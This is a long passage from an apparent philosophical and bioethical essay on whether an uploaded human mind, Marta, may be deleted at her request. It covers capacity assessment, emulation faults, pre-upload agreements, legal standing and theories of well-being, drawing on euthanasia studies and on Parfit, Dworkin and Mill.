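Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. Of 585 patients admitted, 168 were well enough and agreed to take part. According to PsychiatryOnline, they stayed for an average of 22 days. Their ratings usually changed little, with median changes below 10 millimetres over every interval from twelve hours to thirty days. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres within twelve hours and 68 millimetres within thirty days. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being were the main predictors of the ratings.

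These patients were dying, and a low rating is not a request for death, so the numbers do not apply directly to Marta. They do show that a single interview can catch a patient at an unrepresentative moment. Marta has repeated her request for eighteen months, so it is not a passing mood. But a constant fault in her emulation could cause lasting despair, so persistence alone does not show that her wish is sound.

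Patients who seek euthanasia for psychiatric suffering are a closer comparison, because most of them could live for many years. *Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients* (Thienpont, Verhofstadt and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the files of 77 women and 23 men, with an average age of 47. They were consecutive outpatients who made such requests between October 2007 and December 2011, and they were followed to the end of 2012. HealthDay's *Psychiatric woes often drive euthanasia requests in Belgium* reported that doctors approved 48 of the requests and carried out 35. Eight patients cancelled or postponed because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Six of the 100 died by suicide.

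The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these patients would have changed their minds if their doctors had refused. Still, the eight who held back are relevant to Marta's family, who may be making her more determined to be shut down by refusing to allow it under any conditions.

Doctors who assess psychiatric requests for euthanasia in the Netherlands sometimes disagree. A Dutch *Case report* on organ donation after euthanasia explains that in psychiatric cases a psychiatrist with expertise in the patient's condition must give an opinion, partly to establish whether the patient is competent. In 2016 Scott Kim and two colleagues analysed 66 published psychiatric cases and found that the doctors had disagreed in 16. A companion study of the same cases found disagreement specifically about capacity in eight, and in more than half of the summaries the doctors gave only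 an overall judgement of capacity. All 66 patients had died by euthanasia or assisted suicide, so the sample excludes requests that doctors refused. *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide* (Bosma, Mink and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the review committees publish only a selection of their cases.

Dutch doctors used to rarely approve euthanasia for psychiatric patients. *Public and physicians' support for euthanasia in people suffering from psychiatric disorders* reports that they granted about 5% of such requests, and that these cases made up 1% of the 6,585 reported. For 2024, the review committees counted 219 psychiatric cases among 9,958, or about 2%. These figures don't measure how often doctors judged patients' capacity correctly.

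An acute crisis needs a different response from a considered request. In a crisis, the wish to be deleted tends to be new and urgent, and it often weakens as the distress passes. A considered request persists on good days as well as bad, and the person can discuss the alternatives calmly. If Marta had first asked for deletion last night, after a quarrel with her daughter or a sudden change in mood, she would need company, relief and treatment straight away, and nobody should start arranging her deletion. Her actual request appears to be considered, though she could still have a crisis later and need the same care as anyone else.

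### When a fault may be the cause

A psychiatrist who meets a despairing patient checks for physical causes, such as thyroid disease or a drug that lowers mood. With an upload, someone must also check the emulation, because brain models leave things out, as Eon's did. If Marta's programmers set some of her simulated dopamine signals too low, she might lose interest in everything she used to enjoy and conclude that her life was over.

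Engineers could investigate Marta's request in ways that no psychiatrist can. They could read every value in her state, search the logs to see whether her mood sank after an update, and compare her with any recordings of neural activity made while the living Marta was healthy. But they would have no reference for which values amount to despair. Six years of new experience would change anyone's brain, as would grief or boredom, so a difference from the living Marta is not necessarily a fault.

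Even a proven fault would not settle whether Marta's request counts. Pain also makes people want to die, and doctors offer relief without assuming that everyone in pain lacks capacity. The assessors should ask how the fault affects her four abilities. If it leaves them intact, she may refuse the repair, just as Ms B could refuse one-way weaning. If it stops her from imagining any future, it has damaged her appreciation, and the company should try to repair it before anyone acts on her request. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* makes the same point about patients, because treatment can sometimes restore their capacity.

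Repairing a fault can also be a way of getting rid of the request. A good test is whether the engineers would still make the change if they knew that Marta would be just as determined afterwards. They would if her dopamine signals were running at half their proper strength. If they would change a setting only because she keeps asking to be deleted, they are replacing her judgement with someone else's. They should therefore write down the fault and the correct value before they find out how the change affects her wish. The correct value is the one that matches how the living Marta's brain worked, so if she was always melancholy, they should not treat that as a fault, even if a different value would make her more cheerful.

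Antidepressants also change what people want by changing how they feel, but they usually take weeks to work, and a patient who dislikes the effect can normally stop. An edit could change Marta between one thought and the next, which is a reason to hold engineers to this standard. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone who changes her own motives may become unwilling to change them back, because she would be deciding with the new ones. As a safeguard, they suggest letting an earlier saved state of the mind observe the results and approve or veto the change. The company would start a snapshot of Marta from before the repair and let it meet the repaired version. The snapshot's opinion would be valuable, but the company would then be running a second mind that might also want deletion.

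### Edits, rewinds and copies

Relatives or hosts could also edit Marta's motives until she stopped asking to be shut down. Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent does not reliably protect a digital mind when someone has engineered that consent. The same is true of contentment. If Marta thanked her family for the edit, her thanks would be a result of it and would not show that it had been good for her.

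Other methods don't change her motives. The company could restore her from a snapshot taken the day before her first request, and do so again whenever she asked, so that no request ever seemed to last. It could also experiment on exact copies of her, which Bostrom and Shulman point out would let someone find a mind's psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack on them. Marta's son could try five hundred appeals on five hundred copies, find the one that made her give in, and then use it on Marta herself. Observers would think she had changed her mind freely.

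A company that wanted to be rid of her could use the same methods to produce a request for deletion. Assessors should therefore examine both the request and any withdrawal of it, using logs that neither the family nor the company can alter.

Assessors would learn little by interviewing copies of Marta as well, even if ten copies all asked for deletion, because they would share her memories, her temperament and any fault in her emulation. If *n* answers have an average correlation of *r* with one another, a standard formula for the approximate number of independent answers that would carry the same information is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). If the correlation is 0.9, ten interviews provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones (10 / 9.1).

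Interviewing copies of Marta could reveal whether her answer depends on the interviewer, the hour or the wording of the question. But each copy would be a person who might want to be deleted. An assessor can learn much of this by talking to Marta herself on several different days.

### What the law says now

No jurisdiction appears to give an upload legal standing, which is the right to bring a case in its own name. Legally, the woman the company scanned is dead. The upload would probably count as data on the company's computers, under a contract with whoever pays the bill. The Mental Capacity Act would not help her until a court accepted that she was a person. Her family's control over her would come from that contract, which might also let them delete her whether or not she had asked.

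In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) writes that the law could treat an upload as property, as something with some protections but not personhood, or as a full legal person. He illustrates the danger of treating it as property with an upload whose family switches it on for birthdays and holidays because they cannot let go. Only full legal personhood would clearly allow Marta to sue. Muzyka points out that it would also complicate inheritance, since an upload that was legally the same person as the dead woman might keep her property and her debts.

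Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws denying personhood to AI and to inanimate objects. None of these laws mentions uploads. Marta's lawyer could argue that "artificial intelligence" means a mind that engineers designed, whereas hers developed in a human brain. The other side would reply that she is software running on a machine, that most people would call this artificial intelligence, and that a computer is an inanimate object anyway. She would probably lose unless the legislature made an exception.

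Proposals for new rights have mostly focused on the opposite danger. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes a list of rights that would protect emulations from being shut down, or having their code altered, against their will. The list doesn't include a right to be shut down on request, but it does include a general right of self-determination that could cover Marta's case.

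### Who should decide

If Marta has capacity, the decision is hers, and others need only assess whether she has it. The possible assessors differ in what they know, what they stand to lose and what they control.

| | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Power over the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | know her character and history well | severe, since they would lose her; other families might want to stop paying | indirect, through the contract and the bill |
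| Hosting company | knows about faults, edits and snapshots | severe, since it earns fees and may be liable for faults | complete |
| Doctor | can assess capacity and mental illness, but not software | small if neither the family nor the company chooses or pays the doctor | none |
| Court | knows only what others tell it | usually the smallest | can order the company to act |
| Independent advocate | knows her wishes from private conversations | small if the funding is independent | none, but could bring her case to court |

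The relatives should be witnesses. Appelbaum notes that family members can help an assessor, and Marta's husband may be the first to notice that she no longer sounds like herself. But people who cannot bear to lose her should not have the final say on whether she is competent to choose shutdown. The company should not be the judge either, because it has to supply the records and carry out the decision. An independent doctor can assess her capacity, an independent engineer can look for faults, and a court can resolve disagreements and enforce the result.

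Marta also needs someone outside the computer to speak for her. English law provides independent mental capacity advocates, and East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet* describes them as helping people who lack capacity for important decisions and have no family, friends or legal representative. Marta would not qualify, because she has a family and claims to have capacity. But her family is the reason she needs an advocate, so a law for uploads would have to provide one whenever relatives or hosts oppose the request.

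Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that official protectors would be reliable. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability: one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Emulations are extremely vulnerable by this definition because anyone with access to the computer can erase or change them. Chomanski is thinking mainly of minds that need protection to stay alive. If having the option to be deleted can count as part of flourishing, the definition also covers Marta, because only the company can delete her and it is currently free to refuse.

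On Chomanski's account, Marta would become less vulnerable if more people could give her what she needs or if the company had less freedom to withhold it. Regulation could limit that freedom, but he argues that self-interested and ignorant people would run the regulator too. He cites studies that found no benefit to children from mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services, and he notes that there is little evidence that research ethics boards protect research participants. He prefers competition. Emulations would earn money and hire protection agencies, switching if dissatisfied, or choose among jurisdictions that wanted their taxes.

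This suits Marta less well than it suits an upload that wants to go on living. Her family pays for her hosting, so she may have no money of her own. An agency that charged her every month would also lose a customer when she died, which gives it a reason to advise her to wait. A fixed fee, due whatever she decides, would reduce that problem. Competition could still help by letting her choose her advocate and one of her assessors, while a court kept the power to compel the company. Chomanski's doubts about officials also apply to judges, so the court should give written reasons and Marta should be able to appeal.

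### A workable procedure

Belgian law offers a starting point. According to *Ghent University Hospital’s protocol regarding the procedure concerning euthanasia and psychological suffering*, patients who are not expected to die soon must wait at least a month after a written request, and their doctor must consult at least two other physicians, including a psychiatrist. An upload needs further safeguards against faults and tampering. A legislature could require these steps:

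1. **Secure her state and her voice.** When Marta first makes a clear request, the company notifies the court, preserves its logs and stops all edits except those needed to keep her running safely. It gives her a private channel that neither her family nor its own staff can monitor.
2. **Check for a crisis.** A clinician speaks to her the same day. If she is in acute distress, care comes first, and the clinician returns to the request when she is calmer.
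3. **Appoint an advocate.** Marta chooses one from an independent list. A public fund, financed by a levy on all hosting companies, pays the advocate the same fee whatever she decides.
4. **Inspect the emulation.** Independent engineers look for faults, unexplained edits and restored snapshots. They describe any repair in writing before testing its effect on her wish, and she may refuse it if she has capacity.
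5. **Assess her capacity twice.** Two assessors, one of them a psychiatrist, interview her separately and then again at least a month later. They use a structured interview and report on each of the four abilities.
6. **Hear the family.** Her relatives can give evidence about her character, suggest changes to her life and talk to her if she agrees. They have no veto.
7. **Let the court rule.** A judge presumes that Marta has capacity, and anyone who denies it must prove the case on the balance of probabilities. If the assessors disagree, the judge hears a third.
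8. **Confirm and carry out her decision.** Marta confirms her request on the day and can withdraw it until the erasure is complete. A willing engineer then deletes her, and an independent inspector checks that no snapshot remains.

The process needs a deadline, or the family could keep Marta running by prolonging it. Six months should be enough if she runs at normal speed, but at ten times that speed she would live through five years, so the limit should be measured in the time she experiences. She could also ask the company to pause her between interviews. If the engineers can verify from logs that she has been asking for eighteen months, the court should shorten the wait to account for that.

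If the court finds that she lacks capacity, the company should try to fix the cause, and the assessors should then test her again. If nobody can restore her capacity, the court should appoint someone other than her relatives to decide for her, and that person should take account of any wishes she expressed before uploading.

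## Does an agreement made before uploading bind the uploaded mind?

Suppose that a month before she died, Marta signed an agreement. She promised to stay with her family for thirty years after the upload, and her family and the company promised in return to keep her running for those thirty years, even if she later asked them to stop. Six years have passed, and her husband says he is only holding her to her word.

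People often have to keep promises they have come to regret. But Marta's husband can appeal to this principle only if the upload made the promise, and only if a promise of this kind entitles him to keep her running by force.

### Whether the same person signed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* sets out philosophers' two main accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits connects them, and connects the earlier person to nobody else. On this view the upload is Marta, so she signed the agreement herself. On the biological view, a human being is an organism and lasts only as long as its biological life. Marta's organism died at 70, so on this view the upload is someone new who has Marta's memories,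 and a different person signed the agreement for her.

Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, argues that neither view answers the question a dying person cares about, which is whether the later experiences will be hers. He thinks no existing theory explains what makes an experience belong to one subject and not another. Asking the upload would not help, because it would remember Marta's life and feel like Marta whether or not it was her. If Gäb is right, nobody can establish that the upload made the promise, which weakens the case of a husband who wants to use a signed agreement to overrule a competent person.

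Marta has to be consistent too. If she calls her computers life support because they have kept her from the consequences of her death at 70, she is claiming to be the same person, so she cannot deny that she signed the agreement.

### How much of the promise survives

In *Is personal identity what matters?* (Parfit, 2007), the philosopher Derek Parfit concludes that the psychological relations matter and that identity has no importance apart from them. Suppose the company starts two uploads from Marta's scan. Both are continuous with her, and neither has a better claim to be her. Two people cannot both be identical to one woman, so the psychological view implies that neither is Marta. Yet each has everything that a single upload would have had. Parfit's conclusion seems to fit promises, since it would be odd if the company could cancel Marta's promise by starting a second upload.

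Parfit distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of such links, so a woman can be continuous with the child she once was even if she has forgotten that child's life. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), he suggests that a promise may bind a person less, or not at all, if she is only weakly connected to the self who made it. Promising on behalf of "all my later selves" might not prevent this, since she can plausibly bind only her present self. Parfit says only that his view makes these claims more plausible.

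This helps the ordinary Marta less than she might hope. If the emulation was accurate, the upload was at first about as closely connected to the woman who signed as anyone is to the person they were the day before. Six years later she still remembers signing, loves the same people and has much the same temperament. She has changed her mind about one very important matter, but if that were enough to make someone a new self, few people would be bound by promises they no longer wanted to keep.

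The Marta who runs at ten times normal speed has a better case. She has experienced sixty years since the signing and would have experienced three hundred by the time the agreement ended. She may now have little in common with the woman who signed. She could also argue that her family is misreading the contract, because the thirty years she agreed to were years as she experiences them.

### Who can release whom

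The family may prefer to rely on the second promise, in which they agreed to keep Marta running whatever she says later. They could claim loyalty to the Marta they knew, and one of Parfit's examples seems to support them. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, and asks her to regard any later self who has lost his ideals as a different man. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that her husband cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to a young man who has, in a sense, ceased to exist.

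Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this breaks Parfit's own rule. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one was giving away somebody else's inheritance, which he had no more right to do than to make a promise for a stranger. Beck adds that the wife will have changed over twenty years too, so her promise should also have weakened.

Beck's objection leaves Marta's family with a dilemma. If the upload is a different self from the woman who signed, the signer could not commit the upload to thirty years. If she is the same self, the family made their promise to her, and she can release them from it. Parfit accepts the common view that a person of sound mind can always release someone who has made her a promise. That leaves only Marta's own promise to stay, which only her family can release her from.

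In Justin Smith-Ruiu's short story *Petition to a Council*, the narrator, uploaded in 2036, was one of 22,349 volunteers who were promised that they would run for ever. In 2094 he asks a governing council to shut him down. The council has allowed this for only six of the volunteers, because it holds that promises cannot be broken. But it made the promise for his benefit, so accepting his petition would not break it. The council also has a motive to misunderstand this, since it makes him and the others manage enormous investment funds.

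The story's narrator complains that he was promised his old identity and has lost it. He slips into the viewpoints of television programmes, an alchemist and a bee, and says "I" only by convention. This complaint could backfire, because the council might answer that only the original man could give up the guarantee. As fiction, the story cannot show what uploading would be like, but it illustrates how a benefit becomes a punishment when the recipient is not allowed to refuse it.

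### Earlier values and lost capacity

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for letting a person's earlier decisions bind their later self. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he discusses Margo, a woman who has dementia and seems perfectly happy. He imagines that, while competent, she had signed an instruction to refuse life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin argued that her doctors should obey it and let her die if she caught pneumonia.

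Dworkin's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* reconstructs it, depends on two kinds of interest. A person has experiential interests in enjoying things and avoiding pain or boredom, and critical interests in having what she values become real, such as her child's success. An experiential interest ends when she can no longer enjoy the thing, but a critical interest can outlast her awareness of it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death. Dworkin thought Margo still has a critical interest in avoiding a life with dementia, although she no longer understands it.

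The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that whoever decides for Margo must do what is best for her as she is now, because the decision can affect only her future. She also questioned whether someone whose psychology has changed so drastically is still the person who signed. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Agnieszka Jaworska, another critic of Dworkin, holds that a patient's present wishes keep their authority as long as she can still value things, even if she needs help to act on her values.

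Marta's family could adapt Dworkin's argument and say that devotion to them was her deepest value, that she expressed it in the agreement, and that six years inside a computer have worn it away. But Dworkin gives the earlier self authority only if the later one has lost the general capacity to act from her own preferences, character and convictions. His principle, which *Precedent Autonomy* (1999) quotes, concerns how to treat a person "if he becomes demented". Marta has kept her capacity, so she can revise her critical interests herself. In an earlier essay, *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin defends the right of competent adults to refuse even a blood transfusion or an amputation that would save their lives.

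So Dworkin and Dresser, who disagree about Margo, both give Marta's family little help. Calling the upload a new individual wouldn't help the family either. The bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that if a patient's successor is still a person, letting the earlier individual control her would violate her rights. If a fault destroyed Marta's capacity tomorrow, Dworkin's argument would favour deletion, because she chose it when she was last competent.

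### Ulysses contracts

A Ulysses contract is an agreement to be held to an earlier choice despite a later change of mind. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes the general problem of a person who expects to make a different choice later from the one she would make now if she could decide in advance. His examples include panicking and binge spending.

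Psychiatric patients sometimes use such contracts. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder might sign an instruction to admit and treat her during her next manic episode, even if she refuses at the time. Dutch law provides for such instructions. The usual defence is that mania distorts her judgement and that she knows this from previous episodes. The contract should describe the signs of an episode, and someone independent should confirm that one has begun. Treatment should be limited in time and aim to restore her judgement. She can then cancel the contract if she thinks it was a mistake.

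Marta was competent when she signed, but her agreement has none of the other safeguards. She had never been an upload, so she had no experience of what she was guarding against. The agreement would hold her for another twenty-four years, with no recovery after which she could reconsider. Schelling's examples are mostly brief lapses, whereas Marta has made the same request for eighteen months. A clause allowing the company to delay deletion for a few weeks while clinicians treated an acute crisis would be much easier to defend.

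Parfit mentions a smoker who asks a friend never to give her cigarettes, even if she begs. He thinks the friend may refuse her later because addiction clouds her judgement. Refusing does not require the friend to lock her in the house. Marta's family wants to do something closer to locking her in, and has no evidence that anything has clouded Marta's judgement.

### Slavery contracts and personal service

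Even if Marta did make the promise and it still binds her, her husband must also show that he may force her to keep it, because a valid promise does not always give him that right. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a person who sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that we normally respect people's choices because we respect their freedom, but this person uses his freedom once to give up all later use of it. Respect for freedom therefore gives nobody a reason to enforce the sale.

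Marta's husband can fairly reply that the contract lasts only thirty years, and that agreeing to keep someone company is not slavery. It still resembles slavery in one respect, because Marta could not leave during the term whatever happened to her. Opponents of assisted dying also turn Mill's argument around and say that choosing death gives up freedom even more completely than choosing slavery. But an enslaved person goes on living while others overrule their will, whereas after Marta's death there would be nobody left for her decision to constrain.

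Mill wrote that a person who encourages someone else to build his plans on her promise acquires obligations to him, which other considerations may outweigh but which she may not ignore. He denied that she must keep the promise at any cost to her own happiness. This seems the right way to treat Marta's promise. If her husband sold their house or gave up the chance of a different life because she had promised to stay, she owes him an explanation, time to prepare, and perhaps a few more months. Her obligation would be stronger in the variant where she is 38 and made the promise for her young child.

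Courts similarly distinguish between holding someone liable for breaking a contract and forcing them to perform it. In the English case *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only at one London theatre, then accepted a better offer from another. The court forbade her to sing at the rival theatre, but the judge said he could not make her sing at the first. Common-law courts still generally refuse to order people to perform personal services, and award money instead. Armies are an exception, because they can punish volunteers who leave early.

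Enforcing the contract would mean confining Marta herself, whereas Wagner could at least stay at home. This makes her husband's position worse, even if he says he isn't asking her to perform anything. She need not talk to him, and the computers will run without her cooperation, but she would still be confined. A court could order her to compensate him if she had any money, but it would have no good precedent for forcing her to continue existing.

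### Consent to an unfamiliar life

Nobody who signs an uploading agreement can know from experience what an uploaded life is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such choices transformative in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about, so they cannot choose by imagining how the result will feel. Parents can still consent to having a child, so this kind of ignorance does not void every agreement. Marta could validly agree to try being an upload if the company told her what it knew, including how poorly anyone could predict the result.

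Agreeing never to stop is different from agreeing to be uploaded, because it rules out withdrawing later. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill argued that the case for trusting people's judgement of their own interests is weak when they decide about a distant future they have not experienced and cannot reverse the decision if experience shows it was wrong. Similarly, volunteers in medical research may consent to an experimental treatment whose effects nobody knows, partly because they may withdraw later.

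Marta's request to be deleted is better informed than the agreement she signed, because she now has six years' experience of the life she wants to end and had none then. Mill's point might seem to count against deletion too, since it is also irrevocable and would rule out any future in which she came to enjoy that life. But that is no reason to let the earlier decision override her request.

Gäb concludes that a dying person should probably accept uploading, because it is a gamble in which she has nothing to lose. She has nothing to lose only if she can later choose to be shut down. An agreement to keep running for thirty years could leave her with decades of a life she does not want, and the company would have to explain this risk before she signed.

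### An earlier instruction to delete

The reverse case tests whether these arguments simply favour death. Suppose Marta had left an instruction to delete the upload after five years, to avoid burdening her family, and the upload now wants to live. If the upload is competent, the company must ignore the instruction. *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives the example of a patient who agrees to a dental operation and changes his mind beforehand. His dentist has to follow the later decision, and operating anyway would be forced treatment. If the upload is a new person, the answer is even clearer, because Marta cannot authorise anyone to kill somebody else.

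The case is harder if the upload has lost the capacity to decide for herself but still seems content. Doctors already face this problem with dementia. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* examines a Dutch case and asks whether clinicians should follow the directive or the patient's present wishes and interests. Dworkin would generally favour the directive, and Dresser the present interests of a contented patient. With an upload, the question arises only if the company cannot restore her capacity.

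## Could being kept running be good for the mind against its wishes?

Marta's family could stop relying on the contract and still think she is making a terrible mistake. Their case would then be paternalist: they would be overriding her choice for her own good. It is a stronger case than most doctors have for overriding a patient's refusal of treatment. Patients who refuse a ventilator usually give up a short or painful life, whereas Marta is in no pain, has people who love her and could go on for centuries. The company could also delete her later if it had been wrong to refuse, but it could not undo a wrongful deletion.

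### What deletion would take away

Marta will not exist after she is deleted, so she will not suffer from it, and her family has to explain how deletion could be bad for her. The usual explanation is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for a person because of the good life she would otherwise have had. Nagel (1970) defends a version of it in *Death*. He argues that the harm is the life lost, not the time spent dead. Shakespeare has been dead about three centuries longer than Proust, but that does not make his death a greater misfortune. Nagel counts perception, thought and activity as good in themselves, even in a life of mixed fortunes, and thinks more of them is better than less, though he allows that enough suffering can outweigh them.

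Nagel's main doubt was whether death is a misfortune after a normal lifespan. People regard the death of Keats in his twenties as tragic, but not the death of Tolstoy at 82. Perhaps missing years that no human could expect is no misfortune, just as blindness is no misfortune for a mole. Nagel still suspected that dying at 82, or even at 806, might be terrible. Uploads have no normal lifespan, so Marta cannot answer her family by saying that she has already had the usual number of years.

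In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) apply the account to Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of people. They suggest that if the company treated Emma well in other ways, death would be much worse for her than for a typical human, because it could deprive her of an indefinitely long life. By this reasoning, Marta could lose more by dying than Keats did.

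But on the deprivation account, death is bad only if the lost years would have been good. Bradley and Saad also remark that the company's best defence for destroying copies of Emma may be that its other abuses make existing worse for them than being destroyed. A long future therefore makes the choice matter more without showing which option is better. Marta's family does not abuse her as the company abuses Emma, but they still have to show that the centuries ahead would be good for her.

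McMahan's amendment to the account makes those centuries count for less. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that the badness of death depends on the victim's present stake in the future, as well as on how much good that future contains. A fetus that dies loses a whole life, but it has almost no psychological connection to the adult who would have lived it, so McMahan thinks that its stake is weak. A simple way to write the idea is:

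stake = the sum, over all future years, of (good in that year × connection to the self who would enjoy it)

The connection runs from 0 to 1. McMahan gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose every future year is equally good and Marta's connection to her future self halves with every 20 years of experience. Her stake in an endless life is worth about 29 fully connected years. By the same measure, someone with 50 years left to live has a stake of about 24, so everything after the first 50 years adds only about five to Marta's stake.

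Marta's wish to die does not directly reduce her stake, which depends on how the future would benefit her, not on how much she cares about it. In *Preferences, Death, and Killing*, McMahan (1992) considers a rival account, on which death is bad only because it frustrates desires. Deletion would frustrate few of Marta's desires and satisfy her strongest one. But this account also implies that a despairing 20-year-old who wants nothing from the future would lose nothing by dying, which is hard to believe. Marta's family can therefore fairly say that she might lose something valuable even if she no longer wants it.

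### Whether her life is good for her

Whether the years lost to a shutdown would be good for the mind depends on what makes a life go well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit sorted the main theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists say that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. Desire theorists say that a life goes well if the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as love and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

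According to hedonism, a year with neither pleasure nor pain is worth nothing, so Marta's freedom from pain is not enough to make another year good for her. But if she enjoys her daughter's calls more than she dislikes the rest of the day, another year is good for her even though she does not want it. Hedonism also implies that editing her to take intense pleasure in staring at a wall, then running her faster to fit more of it in, would be good for her. Few relatives would consider that kind, so the family probably does not believe that only pleasure matters.

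The simplest desire theory favours deletion, because that is what Marta most wants. Her family might reply that if she continues, they can satisfy small desires of hers every day, and that over centuries these satisfactions will add up. Parfit answers this well by imagining an offer to addict someone to a drug that gives no pleasure, with a free supply for life. She would wake every morning with an intense desire for the drug and satisfy it at once, but her life would not be better for it. He therefore prefers a version of the theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole, which include Marta's wish for hers to end. The family could also argue that only informed desires count, and that she would want to live if she knew how much she would enjoy the next decade. But after eighteen months of discussion, they should be able to say which fact she doesn't know.

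Objective list theories of well-being support the family's case more strongly, since Marta's life contains love, conversation and time to learn. But many lists also include autonomy, which the family is taking from her. Some of the other goods seem to require willing participation. Friendship, for example, is worth less to someone who stays only because she cannot leave. Parfit suggested that what is best for people may be to want and enjoy things worth having, and that neither pleasure nor the listed goods are worth much alone. On this view, Marta's unwillingness removes part of the value of what her family offers.

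Suppose her days are pleasant enough and she still wants to stop. Hedonism then favours keeping her running, while the better version of desire theory favours deletion. An objective list theory could support either, depending on how much weight it gives autonomy. No measurement of her brain would settle the disagreement. The family can say that hosting benefits her according to a reasonable theory, but she can just as reasonably reject that theory, and she bears the consequences of the decision.

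### Whether a very long life stays good

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that an endless life could remain worth living. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, is 342 years old. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Nothing interests her any more, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that the person will be alive, as when Marta wants a quiet room if she has to be here tomorrow. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives her a reason to be here tomorrow. Williams thought death was a misfortune for anyone who still had categorical desires, but that in an endless life they would run out. If Elina's character stays the same, eventually everything that could matter to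 her will have happened. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, the later woman may be happy, but that future has too little to do with what Elina cares about now to give her a reason to want it.

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer replied that only some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may never need to do it again. But people can enjoy food, music and sex indefinitely if they space them out and vary them enough. Fischer also thought Williams was too strict about character. People change greatly between 20 and 70, yet a 20-year-old can care about her old age if she expects to change through her own experience and reflection.

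Fischer is probably right that an endless life need not go badly for everyone, since some people tire of things much more slowly than others. But we can't infer from this how long Marta's life would stay interesting to her. Bradley and Saad are more pessimistic in their story, where Emma's performance falls sharply once she has experienced more than a hundred years, even though her hardware does not age. The company therefore keeps resetting her.

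Williams's argument shows very little about six years, because he was writing about a life without end and gave no age at which boredom should arrive. When Marta first asked for deletion, she had 76 years of experience, and many people of that age are busy and happy. The fast Marta had 130, more than any human on record but far fewer than Elina. Marta therefore cannot prove that her life is finished by citing Williams, and Fischer's argument doesn't prove her family right either.

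Williams's distinction still helps in understanding Marta's request, because an assessor could ask her whether anything makes her want to be here next year. If nothing does, she may be depressed or her emulation may be faulty, which someone should check, but she may also have done what she wanted to do. Williams's argument also weakens the family's claim about how much she would lose. They can't simply multiply the value of one good year by several centuries if the later years might be empty, or might belong to someone in whom she has little stake.

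### How well outsiders judge other people's lives

Marta's family might have better grounds for telling her to wait, because people often misjudge lives they would not want. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) studied patients who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes, although some recover a little speech or movement.

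In January 2008 the researchers wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. All 65 had been locked in for more than a year, and half of them for eight years or longer. They rated their well-being on a scale from −5, for the worst period of their lives, to +5, for the best period before the illness. Forty-seven patients (72%) rated it zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 (28%) rated it below zero, with a median of −4. Only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it.

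These figures are probably too favourable. The unhappiest patients may not have replied, and carers helped to fill in the questionnaires. Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. This may mean that people adapt, but Bruno and colleagues point out that it could also mean that unhappy patients die sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes some reassuring evidence from 39 locked-in patients surveyed in 2007 and again in 2013, nearly 75% of whom reported a stable or improved quality of life.

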